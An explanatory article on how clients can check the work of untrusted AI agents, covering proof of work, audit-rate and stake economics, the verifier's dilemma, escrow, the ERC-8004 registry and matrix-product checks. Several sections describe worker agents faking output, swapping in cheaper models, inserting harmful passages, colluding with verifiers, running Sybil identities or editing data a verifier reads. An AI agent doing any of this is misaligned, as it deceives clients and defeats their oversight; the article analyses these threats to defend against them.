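# Verifying the Work of Untrusted AI Agents When Checking Is Cheaper Than Doing

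## What does it mean to verify an agent's output without trusting the agent?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation. Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents, some of which belong to strangers. A client that delegates to a stranger's agent can try to find out whether the stranger deserves trust, or it can check the work it gets back. Checking is attractive when it takes much less effort than doing the work.

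Suppose a conference organiser's agent needs a schedule for 120 talks that meets fifty constraints, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once, giving each talk a room large enough for its audience, and holding every remote talk in the one room with a video link. It hires an unknown agent from an online directory. The hired agent spends three hours of computing on the search, because most arrangements that satisfy forty-nine constraints break the fiftieth. A short program can check the finished schedule in about three milliseconds, because it only has to test each constraint. If the schedule passes, the organiser's agent can use it regardless of who built the hired agent, which model it runs on, or whether it is honest.

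The *client* is the agent or person who requests and receives the work, and the *worker* is the untrusted agent that does it. Cryptographers used these roles long before they were applied to AI agents. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) describes a weak client that outsources a computation to untrusted workers and receives a result with a proof. The *verifier* checks the output and may be the client, a third party or a program. In this example, it is the short program on the organiser's own machine.

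Let G be the effort needed to generate the work and V the effort needed to verify it. In the example, G is 10,800 seconds and V is 0.003 seconds, so G/V is 3.6 million. A large gap like this is called *asymmetric effort*. When G/V is close to 1, the client might as well do the job itself.

The ratio leaves out the time needed to prepare the check, so checking is often fast only from the second job onward. If the organiser's agent needs an hour to write the checking program, the advantage for a single schedule shrinks from 3.6 million to 3. With a preparation time P and k jobs of the same kind, the ratio becomes kG/(P + kV), which is about 3,000 for a thousand schedules. The protocol of Gennaro and colleagues also requires a one-time preparation by the client, which takes longer as the whole computation grows. After that, the client checks each result in time that grows only with the length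 of the output.

### The parts of a check

Every check measures the work against a *specification*, the precise statement of what counts as acceptable. For the schedule, this is the list of fifty constraints, written so that a program can decide whether each one is met. The check covers only those fifty, so if the organiser forgot to write down that the keynote speaker lands at noon, a schedule with the keynote at nine passes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which a hired agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each action it takes. Even with such proofs, the paper acknowledges, enforcement cannot fix an agreement that specifies the wrong thing. Some requirements, such as that a hotel suit a family, are also hard to express as formulas. For those, the contracts name a fixed model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict is treated as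 the truth. This makes the clause enforceable, but the model's opinion of what the family wants replaces what the family actually wants.

*Soundness* means that the check rejects bad work, except with a small stated probability. A program that tests all fifty constraints is sound. One that tests ten of them, picked at random, will catch a schedule that breaks exactly one constraint only 20% of the time. *Completeness* means that the check accepts good work. A program that treats a talk ending at eleven as a clash with a talk starting at eleven is not complete, because it will reject good schedules. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. A failure of soundness harms the client, while a failure of completeness harms the honest worker, who loses three hours of computing and probably the fee.

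Some answers, such as a schedule, are quick to check as they stand. But if the worker reports only that no schedule can meet all fifty constraints, the client can't check the claim without repeating the search. A *certificate* is extra data that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check. Here, the worker might point to four remote talks that all need the room with the video link on a morning when that room has only three free slots. The client can confirm this in a moment, however long the worker took to find it.

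A *commitment* is a short fingerprint of some data that makes any later change to the data detectable. It is usually made with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. If client and worker exchange the fingerprint of the constraint file before work begins, neither can later pass off a different list as the original. The worker can also commit to its finished schedule before the client draws ten constraints to test, so that it can't alter the schedule to satisfy those ten. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) applies the idea to agents that pass a task down a line. Each message carries the sender's signature and the hash of the previous message, so tampering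 with an earlier step can be detected. A commitment doesn't show that the data was correct to begin with, so a room list that was wrong from the start will still match its fingerprint.

### The right model and the right answer

"Verification" can mean two things. A *provenance check* establishes whether the worker ran the promised model or program on the agreed input, while a *correctness check* establishes whether the output meets the specification, however the worker produced it.

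Suppose the organiser's contract names a particular large model and sets the price accordingly. One worker runs that model on the right constraints, but the model puts two talks in Room 3 at ten o'clock, so the output passes a provenance check and fails a correctness check. Another worker secretly runs a free scheduling program instead and keeps the money saved. The resulting schedule meets all fifty constraints, though it would fail the provenance check. An organiser with a good checking program has little reason to object to this, except to the price.

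Provenance matters more when the answer is hard to check, as with a market report or a summary of a long legal file. The best available evidence may then be that a capable model did the work. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) consider a worker that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, and one that slips a few harmful passages into an otherwise genuine output. They also expect demand for provenance checks from regulated industries such as finance, where a firm may have to show that a certified model wrote a report. Their method is not designed to catch hallucinations, so if the promised model invents a figure, the output will still pass.

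Much of the formal literature defines soundness in terms of provenance. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, write the condition for a transaction t with proof π as

V(t, π) = accept ⟹ output(t) = claimed(t),

where V is the verification function (here a yes-or-no test, not a cost). In words: if the verifier accepts, the computation really gave the output that the worker claims. For a program that adds up a payroll, this settles correctness too, because running the program properly is all there is to getting the sum right. For a language model it settles much less, since the "output" is whatever text the model happened to produce.

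Labels of origin are weaker still. *AI Identity* (2026) separates the provenance of an agent (which model, trained on what data, deployed by whom) from the provenance of the content it produces, and describes C2PA, an industry standard that embeds a signed record of origin in a digital file. The signature makes later tampering evident, but it cannot show that the signer told the truth, so the recipient still has to trust the signer.

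### Where the trust goes

*Trustless* means that the client doesn't need to trust the worker, though the client must still trust other things. In the schedule example, these are the checking program, the specification, and the data that the verifier reads. A bug in the program or a missing constraint in the specification can let a bad schedule through. Bad data can too, and it is easier to overlook. If the program takes room sizes from the venue's web page and the worker can edit that page, the worker can change Room 3 from 80 seats to 200, and an overcrowded schedule will pass even if the program and the specification are flawless. The web page is then a *manipulable input*, meaning anything the verifier relies on that the worker or an outsider can alter.

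Ciliberto and colleagues work through a case with the same structure. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip, under a contract that allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent prefers a partner hotel that pays commission. That hotel's rating is 5, so no valid proof for the booking exists, and the system refuses to make it. The system does not need to detect the agent's motive. The parties still trust a small proof-checking program, the open software that runs it, and the descriptions of the world that the booking tools rely on.

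That is an improvement because none of the remaining assumptions concerns the hired agent. The parties can justify them once, before they choose an agent, and reuse them with the next one, instead of having to establish trust in each new agent from scratch.

Some authors use "trustless" more strictly. Blockworks' *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto' and the return to first principles* covers a call by Vitalik Buterin and two co-authors for systems that rely on mathematics and consensus. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). Xia and colleagues call a system fully trustless if it rests only on cryptographic assumptions beyond the blockchain itself, and they add one point to its score for each party that somebody must trust, such as the manufacturer of a secure chip. By a similar count, the schedule check scores zero while the organiser's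 agent supplies all the data itself, and one as soon as the check reads the venue's web page.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use "trustless" in the looser sense and put it in quotation marks. They write that tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, allow "trustless" delegation, while open-ended research needs a trusted worker or expensive oversight. The looser sense is more useful for agents that buy and sell ordinary work, provided somebody keeps a list of what the client still trusts.

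### Proof of work

The standard example of work that is harder to do than to check is a proposal to stop junk mail. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) suggested that a sender should have to solve a small puzzle for each message, which the recipient's mail program would check. The puzzle had to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once could not reduce the work per puzzle. In their illustration, solving a puzzle took ten seconds of computing and checking it took a hundredth of a second, a ratio of 1,000.

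Their simplest puzzle asks for a square root modulo a prime p. Given x, the solver must find a number y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by p. With p = 23 and x = 3, one answer is 7, because 49 leaves the remainder 3. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. Finding y by the methods they knew takes about log p multiplications, or roughly a thousand for the 1,024-bit primes they recommended.

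Bitcoin has an enormous gap between the work of finding a valid block and the work of checking it. Under the design in Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper, reproduced in MIT's *L21 Zero knowledge Hashcash Bitcoin*, anyone who adds a block of transactions to the ledger must find a number that, combined with the block's data, gives a hash beginning with a set number of zero bits. No better method than trial and error is known. Each further zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking still takes a single hash. *bitcoin proof of work* (2025) puts the requirement at around 80 zero bits. The network adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) reported a level of 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. At that level, a block takes about 6.2 × 10^23 hashes to find by the formula in *bitcoin mining difficulty*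 (2026), which multiplies the difficulty by 2^32, so G/V is of that order too.

Bitcoin also shows that a "trustless" system can still depend on an assumption about its participants. Nakamoto described a payment system "without relying on trust", but the same paper assumes that honest participants control more computing power than any group of attackers. If an attacker has a majority of the computing power, a merchant can't prevent a payment from being reversed by waiting longer. Against an attacker with 10%, a merchant who wants less than a 0.1% chance of reversal must wait for 5 blocks. Against one with 45%, the wait is 340 blocks, or more than two days.

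Proof of work makes checking hired work look easier than it is. Its specification fits on one line, and its designers chose a puzzle that is much harder to solve than to check. A valid solution is also good evidence that somebody spent the effort, which is rarely true of a schedule or a report. Dwork and Naor admitted that solving their puzzles served no purpose except deterrence. Clients want useful work, so they have to accept however much effort it takes to check relative to doing it.

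Chong and colleagues applied the principle of asymmetric effort to AI agents, using proof of work as their example. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one according to those probabilities and appends it. Running the model again with the same settings, random seed and hardware produces the same text, so a verifier can restart it partway through and compare the results. In their test, the open model Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write 792 tokens, and re-running the last 50 took 2.59 seconds, a ratio of 12.4. The check was faster only because it covered about a sixteenth of the text. When they re-ran the last 400 tokens, about half, the ratio fell to 1.6.

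## Why does cheap checking let agents that do not trust each other cooperate?

Whether a ratio of 12.4 between doing and checking is large enough for the client and worker to cooperate depends on how much the worker gains by cheating, how much it loses if the client catches it, and how much checking the client can afford.

### A single job between strangers

A client offers a price P of $10 for a piece of work that is worth $12 to it. Doing the work honestly costs the worker c = $8 in computing, while producing something that only looks like the work costs c′ = $1. The client and the worker will deal with each other only this once.

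If the client never checks, an honest worker earns $10 − $8 = $2 and a faker earns $10 − $1 = $9, so the worker fakes. The client expects that it would pay $10 for nothing, so it doesn't hire. Both sides miss out on the $2 each would have gained from honest work.

Now suppose the client commits to checking a share p of all jobs (the audit rate), which it picks at random after delivery. A check catches fake work with probability d. A worker that fails a check loses its fee and also its stake S, the money it deposited beforehand. A faker can then expect to earn

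P − c′ − p × d × (P + S),

while an honest worker still earns P − c. Honesty pays at least as well as faking when

p × d × (P + S) ≥ c − c′.

The left-hand side is what the worker expects to lose by faking, and the right-hand side is what it saves, here $7. The cost of a check doesn't appear in this condition, but it determines whether the client can afford the required audit rate.

With no stake and a check that never misses (d = 1), the client must check each job with a probability p of at least 0.7. If the only way to check is to redo the whole job for $8, checking costs an average of $5.60 per job. The client had only $2 to gain, so it still doesn't hire. If a check costs $2, the average falls to $1.40 and the client hires. The client breaks even when a check costs about $2.86, so without a stake the work must cost at least 2.8 times as much as the check. The ratio of 12.4 that Chong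 and colleagues measured would be enough if their short check caught every fake, but that seems unlikely because it covers only a sixteenth of the text.

With a stake of $60, the worker risks $70, so an audit rate of 0.1 deters it from cheating. Even if each audit repeats the whole job, auditing costs the client an average of only $0.80 per job.

| Stake | Cost of one check | Audit rate needed | Average checking cost per job | Client's gain per job |
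|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 | 0.7 | $5.60 | −$3.60 |
| $0 | $2 | 0.7 | $1.40 | $0.60 |
| $60 | $8 | 0.1 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| $60 | $2 | 0.1 | $0.20 | $1.80 |

Stakes can therefore make cooperation possible even when checking takes as much work as doing. In this example, any stake above $18 makes full re-running affordable. But the worker has to own the money and leave it locked up until the client can no longer object. A worker with a hundred open jobs would need $6,000, which shuts out honest newcomers without capital. A stake also can't deter cheating that the check never catches, because with d = 0 the worker expects to lose nothing, however large its deposit. Anyone who can manipulate what the verifier sees can push d towards zero.

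Checks also make mistakes in the other direction. Let f be the chance that a check rejects honest work. Honest workers now lose money too, and the condition becomes

p × (d − f) × (P + S) ≥ c − c′.

With f = 0.05 and the $60 stake, the audit rate rises only slightly, to 0.105, but about one honest job in 190 now costs the worker $70. That averages $0.37 per job, out of a profit of $2. A smaller stake doesn't reduce this average loss, because the client then has to check more often. With no stake, about one honest job in 27 costs the worker $10, which also averages $0.37 per job. If f rises above roughly 22%, honest workers lose money on average, whatever the stake. Fakers do no better at that audit rate, so nobody takes the job.

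### When the client cannot promise to check

We have assumed so far that the client keeps its promise to check. Once the work has arrived, though, the client has a reason not to. If the audit rate has deterred every agent from faking work, then the work is honest and checking it wastes money.

The worker can foresee this too. If the client skips its checks, the worker has a reason to fake the work. Fakes lead the client to start checking again, which makes honesty worthwhile, and once the worker is honest, the client again has a reason to skip checks. Economists call this an *inspection game*. Its only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

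Let q be the share of fake work and V the cost of one check, now in dollars. Suppose that a forfeited stake goes to neither party. A check saves the client the price whenever it catches a fake, which is worth q × d × P on average. The client is indifferent between checking and not checking when this equals V, so

q = V / (d × P).

Cheaper checks don't change the audit rate at which the worker is indifferent between cheating and working honestly, which is 0.7 without a stake. In equilibrium, the client therefore checks as often as before, but the worker cheats less. The amount of cheating is proportional to the cost of a check, so it reaches zero only if checks are free.

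With a $2 check, a fifth of all work is fake. The client then loses $0.40 on average (2 − 12 × 0.2 = −0.40), so the deal works only with a binding promise. With a $0.50 check, 5% of the work is fake and the client keeps $1.40. With a one-cent check, 0.1% is fake and the client keeps almost the full $2. If the client also receives the forfeited stake, it has a stronger reason to check. With a $60 stake and a $2 check, the share of fakes falls to about 3%, but the client would then profit from rejecting good work.

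The problem almost disappears when a check is as quick as the three-millisecond test of the conference schedule, because deciding which deliveries to skip would take more effort than testing them all. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) similarly allow in *It Takes Two* that Bitcoin miners may check blocks honestly even when doing so is slightly irrational, because invalid blocks are so easy to spot. Clients whose checks take more work need some way to commit themselves to checking. For example, they can pay for audits in advance and let a program choose which jobs to audit, using a random number that nobody knows until after delivery.

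Robert Townsend described an economic precursor of these arrangements in 1979 under the name *costly state verification*. In its best-known form, an investor can't observe a borrower's profit without paying for an audit. A good contract then sets a fixed repayment, and the investor audits only a borrower who claims to be unable to make it, much like an ordinary loan with bankruptcy. The investor also has to keep its promise to audit. It would rather break that promise, because if only borrowers in real trouble claim to be in trouble, it learns nothing new from the audit.

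### The verifier's dilemma

A verifier is more tempted to skip checks when a bad result doesn't harm it. Luu and colleagues named this problem the *verifier's dilemma* in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). Miners on Bitcoin and Ethereum are expected to re-run the programs in one another's blocks, but they aren't paid for it. The paper showed that when a program takes significant computation to run, an attacker can either waste the miners' resources or get them to accept a wrong result. On 4 July 2015, some Bitcoin miners built on an invalid block that they had not checked, and the ledger split for a time.

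Zhao and colleagues argue that if a system makes cheating unprofitable, rational workers don't cheat, so a verifier who reports "success" without looking is always right and saves the cost of the check. Once all verifiers reason this way, nothing deters cheating. They also prove a general result for any system in which verifiers report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking costs something. In such a system, no scheme of rewards and fines has an equilibrium in which worker and verifier are both always honest.

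A bounty for catching cheats doesn't eliminate cheating, however large the bounty is. A verifier that earns a bounty R for each fake it catches will check only if the share of fakes times R is at least V, the cost of a check. With a $2 check and a $1,000 bounty, the system settles at one fake in 500. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for any bounded reward. A client that buys news summaries can probably tolerate one fake in 500, but a client whose agent moves money based on each answer may not.

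Adding more verifiers does not help either. *Flow* (2019), which describes a blockchain that assigns computing and checking to different machines, notes that verifiers are tempted to approve results without checking them, even when nobody colludes. Ethereum's protocol still has no technical means of detecting whether a validator checked the transactions before vouching for them, according to *How Much Verifier's Dilemma and Staking Pools Adversely Affect Decentralization of Ethereum* (Homoliak, Hruby and colleagues, 2026).

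One remedy is to plant errors for verifiers to find. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) describes how TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations from Ethereum, injects invalid results at random and rewards whoever detects them. If one job in 50 contains a planted error and a check costs $2, a $100 reward covers the average cost of checking even when no worker ever cheats. The client still pays an average of $2 per job in rewards, the price of a check, so planted errors ensure that checking happens but don't make it cheaper. They also work only if verifiers can't tell them from results that workers have faked.

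Flow instead requires each verifier to prove that it holds information it could only have obtained by running the computation. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) lets anyone challenge a result for a reward and proposes penalties for false alarms, so that challengers don't object to everything.

Zhao and colleagues add *peer prediction*, a method for cases where nobody can establish the truth independently. It pays each verifier according to how its report compares with others' reports on the same job. When this is combined with planted errors, a verifier that reports without checking the work has no expected profit, provided that the other verifiers are honest. Zhao and colleagues also design the payments to withstand a limited number of dishonest verifiers.

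Perhaps the most practical advantage of easy checking is that the client can do it itself, without any of these mechanisms. The client bears the loss if the work is fake, so it has a reason to check that a hired verifier lacks.

### Collusion

A hired verifier may also take a bribe. In the running example, the worker saves $7 by faking and the verifier saves $2 by not looking, so together they have $9 to share. If the client sends one job in 50 to a second, independent verifier, it must put at least $450 of the pair's money at risk to deter them, because they would then lose an average of $9 per job by cheating. If it sends one job in ten, $90 is enough.

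The client can make the bribe harder to arrange by drawing the verifier at random after the worker has committed to its output. It can also promise part of the worker's stake to a verifier that reports an offer, so that neither conspirator can rely on the other. Neither measure helps if the worker and the verifier have the same owner, because they need no bribe. On an open network, one person can run any number of seemingly unrelated agents, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Tomašev and colleagues list both collusion and Sybil attacks among the threats to markets for delegated work. They also warn of clients that falsely report failures to ruin a competitor's reputation.

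### Splitting the task and holding the money

One framework for delegation between agents tries to put the conditions for deterrence in place before work begins. Under *contract-first decomposition*, an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each piece fits an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof.

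Nobody can check a whole market report on electric vans with little effort, but the client's agent can compare the sales figures with their source and recompute the growth rates. Splitting the report into even smaller pieces may not make it easier to check the judgement about which competitors matter. Pieces that pass separately can also fail when combined, for instance if one uses calendar years and another uses financial years, so the way they fit together needs its own specification.

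Tomašev and colleagues propose *escrow*, in which a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) holds the client's money until the work passes. This supports the deterrence condition because the worker risks losing its fee P only if it has not yet received it. A worker paid in advance risks only its stake S, and if S = 0, no audit rate will deter it. If payment comes after delivery instead, the client can take good work and refuse to pay.

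The worker deposits its own stake in the same contract before it starts. The work counts as accepted unless the client challenges it within a fixed period and posts a matching bond, which makes frivolous challenges expensive. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the deposit.

The worker may delegate part of the job to another agent. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C and often can't see its work. In the proposal, B checks C's part, signs a statement that it has done so, and passes the statement up with the finished job. A then checks B's own work and B's checking of C. If C's part causes a loss, A claims against B, and B claims against C. B faces a verifier's dilemma because, when C is usually honest, B can save money by signing without checking, and only the risk of having to compensate A gives it a reason not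 to. For long chains, the paper suggests points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority.

Tomašev and colleagues expect some tasks to be too small to justify negotiation, a contract and a check, so an agent should do them itself. For larger tasks, they describe the cost of checking as a premium for reliability and worry that poorer users will go without verification. They call for mandatory checks on some kinds of work, such as financial transactions.

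The framework was proposed without being tested. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adopts contract-first decomposition to judge platforms where people offer their agents' services to outside clients, but it has no dataset or experiments yet.

### A public registry for agents

*ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft Ethereum standard meant to help agents from different organisations find and assess each other. It defines three public registries. The Identity Registry lists agents and where to reach them, the Reputation Registry collects ratings from clients, and the Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work. Security is meant to be proportional to the value at risk, which is low for a pizza order and high for a medical diagnosis. For valuable work, validators with money at stake can re-run the job. The standard leaves the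 size of the stake and the rules for forfeiting it to other protocols.

The official deployment of ERC-8004 lacks the Validation Registry, which matters most for checking work. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the developers had withdrawn it for rework, while the Identity and Reputation registries were running on more than twenty networks. Some projects offer their own substitutes. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, AgentChain describes a service with escrow, collateral from the worker, and a period in which any observer can dispute the result.

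Registration counts overstate adoption. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a page from a commercial tracker, showed 2.36 million registrations in early December 2026, but only 369 of the 2,520 agent servers ASPERN contacted on 2 December responded successfully. Ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings, and 92% of the rated agents had exactly one rater. A separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, cited in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), called early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow."

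The most detailed evidence comes from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026. About 173,000 agents were registered, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Depending on the network, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

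Ratings are also cheap to manipulate. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Even with ratings capped at 100, one more perfect score would lift the median agent above 90. Adding that score costs $0.0027 in transaction fees on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much.

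Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as probable Sybils because their wallets traced back to a common source of funds. This suggests but doesn't prove that they were Sybils, since a company that funds wallets for its real customers could leave a similar trace. The standard includes a warning against unfiltered averages. Singh sensibly recommends counting only ratings from known clients or ratings with proof of payment, but at most 0.6% of the ratings on any of the three networks had proof of payment.

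In principle, a reputation can work like a stake. An agent that expects to lose future business if a client catches it cheating has more to lose than its fee, so the client can check less often. This works only if a good name is expensive to replace. At a quarter of a cent per rating, a good name adds almost nothing to S, the agent's stake. Singh notes that an owner can also sell a registered identity together with its history, so a clean record may describe someone else's work.

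### Do model agents pay to check?

The deterrence condition assumes that agents weigh the cost of a check against the risk of skipping it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested how language models behave when they have to pay to check. Four agents try to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and for the other puzzles it can see only who has endorsed the answers. In every round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

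Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. To separate trust from general caution, she compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games.

When D was always right, four of the six models learned to check much less.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory and a reliable D |
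|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The results with a reliable D come from only five runs per model, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the small drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant. But the drops for the top four models are large enough to take seriously.

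Some models resumed checking after D made errors. When D failed only in the first game, GPT-5.1 made 1.2 checks per game instead of 0.4, and it aimed nearly half of them at D, up from 7% without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro also singled out D. Opus checked the whole team more often, including teammates that had made no mistakes, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a flawless partner. Sonnet did respond to the timing of errors, aiming 57% of its checks at D after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the same number of failures were further apart.

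GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every scenario, with 3.8 coins per game when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. It kept checking and rarely volunteered, and 99% of its deaths in the scenarios with errors came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. This is evidence against telling agents to check everything regardless of the effort involved, though the game's rules contributed a lot to the result. Delay leads to death in the game, and checking a teammate's puzzle means solving it again, so checking takes no less effort than doing the work.

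A more serious difficulty in applying the results to strangers is that D followed its script whatever the others did. The experiment therefore shows how models learn about a partner's reliability, but not whether their checks would deter a partner that cheats for gain. In the deterrence condition, the required audit rate depends on what the worker stands to gain and lose on the next job, and a clean record changes neither unless the worker has future business to protect. A strategic worker could do ten jobs honestly for a client that behaves like GPT-5.1, then fake the eleventh once checks have become rare.

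## For which tasks is checking cheaper than doing?

Without a stake, the client in the $10 example could afford to hire only if the work cost at least 2.8 times as much as a check. Some tasks exceed that ratio by a factor of millions, while others fall far below it.

### Three groups of tasks

In the first group, checking takes far less effort than doing. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trial division takes 23 divisions, one for each prime up to 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. In 2020, a team spent roughly 2,700 core-years (the work of one processor core for 2,700 years) factoring a 250-digit number, and a laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second. Sudoku puzzles and the conference schedule belong here too. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025),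 adds questions whose answers take a search through hundreds of websites to find but much less time to confirm.

In the second group, checking takes about as much effort as doing. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers. Any check requires reading all the digits, which is already most of the work of adding them. He also lists some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code can take as long as writing your own. Clients often settle for partial checks on such work. *Automation and Validation* gives the example of testing that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs, which is easy and catches some errors but can't establish that the rest is right.

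The third group contains work that takes longer to check than to produce. If a model writes an essay with thirty factual claims in one minute, and a person needs five minutes to look up each claim, checking takes two and a half hours and G/V is 1/150. In Wei's more extreme example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

A task can change groups when its specification changes. Wei puts building a site like Instagram in the first group because any layperson can quickly see whether it works. That is true if "works" means pages load and photos appear. If it also means that no outsider can read private messages, the client needs a security audit, which may take longer than writing the code.

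### What P versus NP does and does not settle

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that an efficient method can check. For example, "Can these talks be arranged to meet these constraints?" is in NP, with a finished schedule as the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that the reverse is false. If they are right, solutions to some problems, including general scheduling, can be checked efficiently but not found efficiently.

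This belief is of limited help to a client. It concerns only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it doesn't cover the essay or the diet. It also concerns the hardest cases as the input grows, so a particular schedule may still be easy to find. Factoring could be easy even if P and NP differ, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP. Even a problem in P, which has an efficient solution, can be much faster to check than to solve; matrix multiplication, discussed below, is an example.

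The definition of NP also treats "yes" and "no" answers differently. One schedule proves that a schedule exists. To prove that none exists, the worker has to rule out every arrangement, and 120 talks with 40 possible slots each can be arranged in about 10^192 ways. Sometimes a short argument rules them all out, as when four remote talks can use only three slots, and a later section describes certificates of this kind. Most researchers believe that for some problems in NP, such a short argument doesn't always exist. Any claim that a result is the best possible raises the same difficulty. "This is a flight for $300" takes a moment to confirm, but "this is the cheapest flight" also asserts that no cheaper one exists.

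### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a client asks a worker to multiply two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and gets back a table C. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is 10^12 for n = 10,000. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the result. The client draws a random column r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the column this gives with C times r. If C is correct, the two columns always agree, so C passes. The three products take at most n² multiplications each, or 3 × 10^8 in total for n = 10,000.

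A small example shows how this check can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the worker returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), the client computes Br = (6, 8), A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so it catches the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), so the client misses it.

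A wrong product passes a single check at most half the time, whatever the size of the tables. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes Dr, so at most one of the two choices can make Dr zero, and the client picks between them at random. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of missing an error to at most 2^-20, about one in a million. They take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes about 167 times as many, and Strassen's faster method, which needs around 1.7 × 10^11, takes about 28 times as many.

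The client must draw r after the worker has delivered C. A worker that knew r in advance could compute A(Br) and fill in any table that gives the same column when multiplied by r.

Often, a task must be large enough before checking it takes much less work than doing it. Freivalds' check is a shortcut for verifying the product of two large matrices, but it saves little on 4 × 4 matrices, where a single random check takes up to 48 multiplications and the full product takes 64. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 4 × 4 matrices in their experiments, so they are nearly right for that size when they write, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut of the kind that Sudoku does.

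### Preparing a check in advance

Wei's main claim, which he calls the *verifier's law*, is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A task is easier to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when checks take a few seconds, can run on many solutions at once, closely track the real quality of the work, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Training works by trying many solutions and reinforcing the better ones, so each of these conditions provides more or clearer feedback.

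His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. This evidence is limited because people who design benchmarks choose tasks that are easy to mark, which leaves few hard-to-mark ones for comparison. But if the law holds even roughly, strangers' agents will tend to be most capable at the jobs that clients can check, which is convenient for clients. The advantage of checking also shrinks as agents improve at a task, because G falls while V stays the same. If the search for the conference schedule took three seconds instead of three hours, the advantage would fall from 3.6 million to 1,000.

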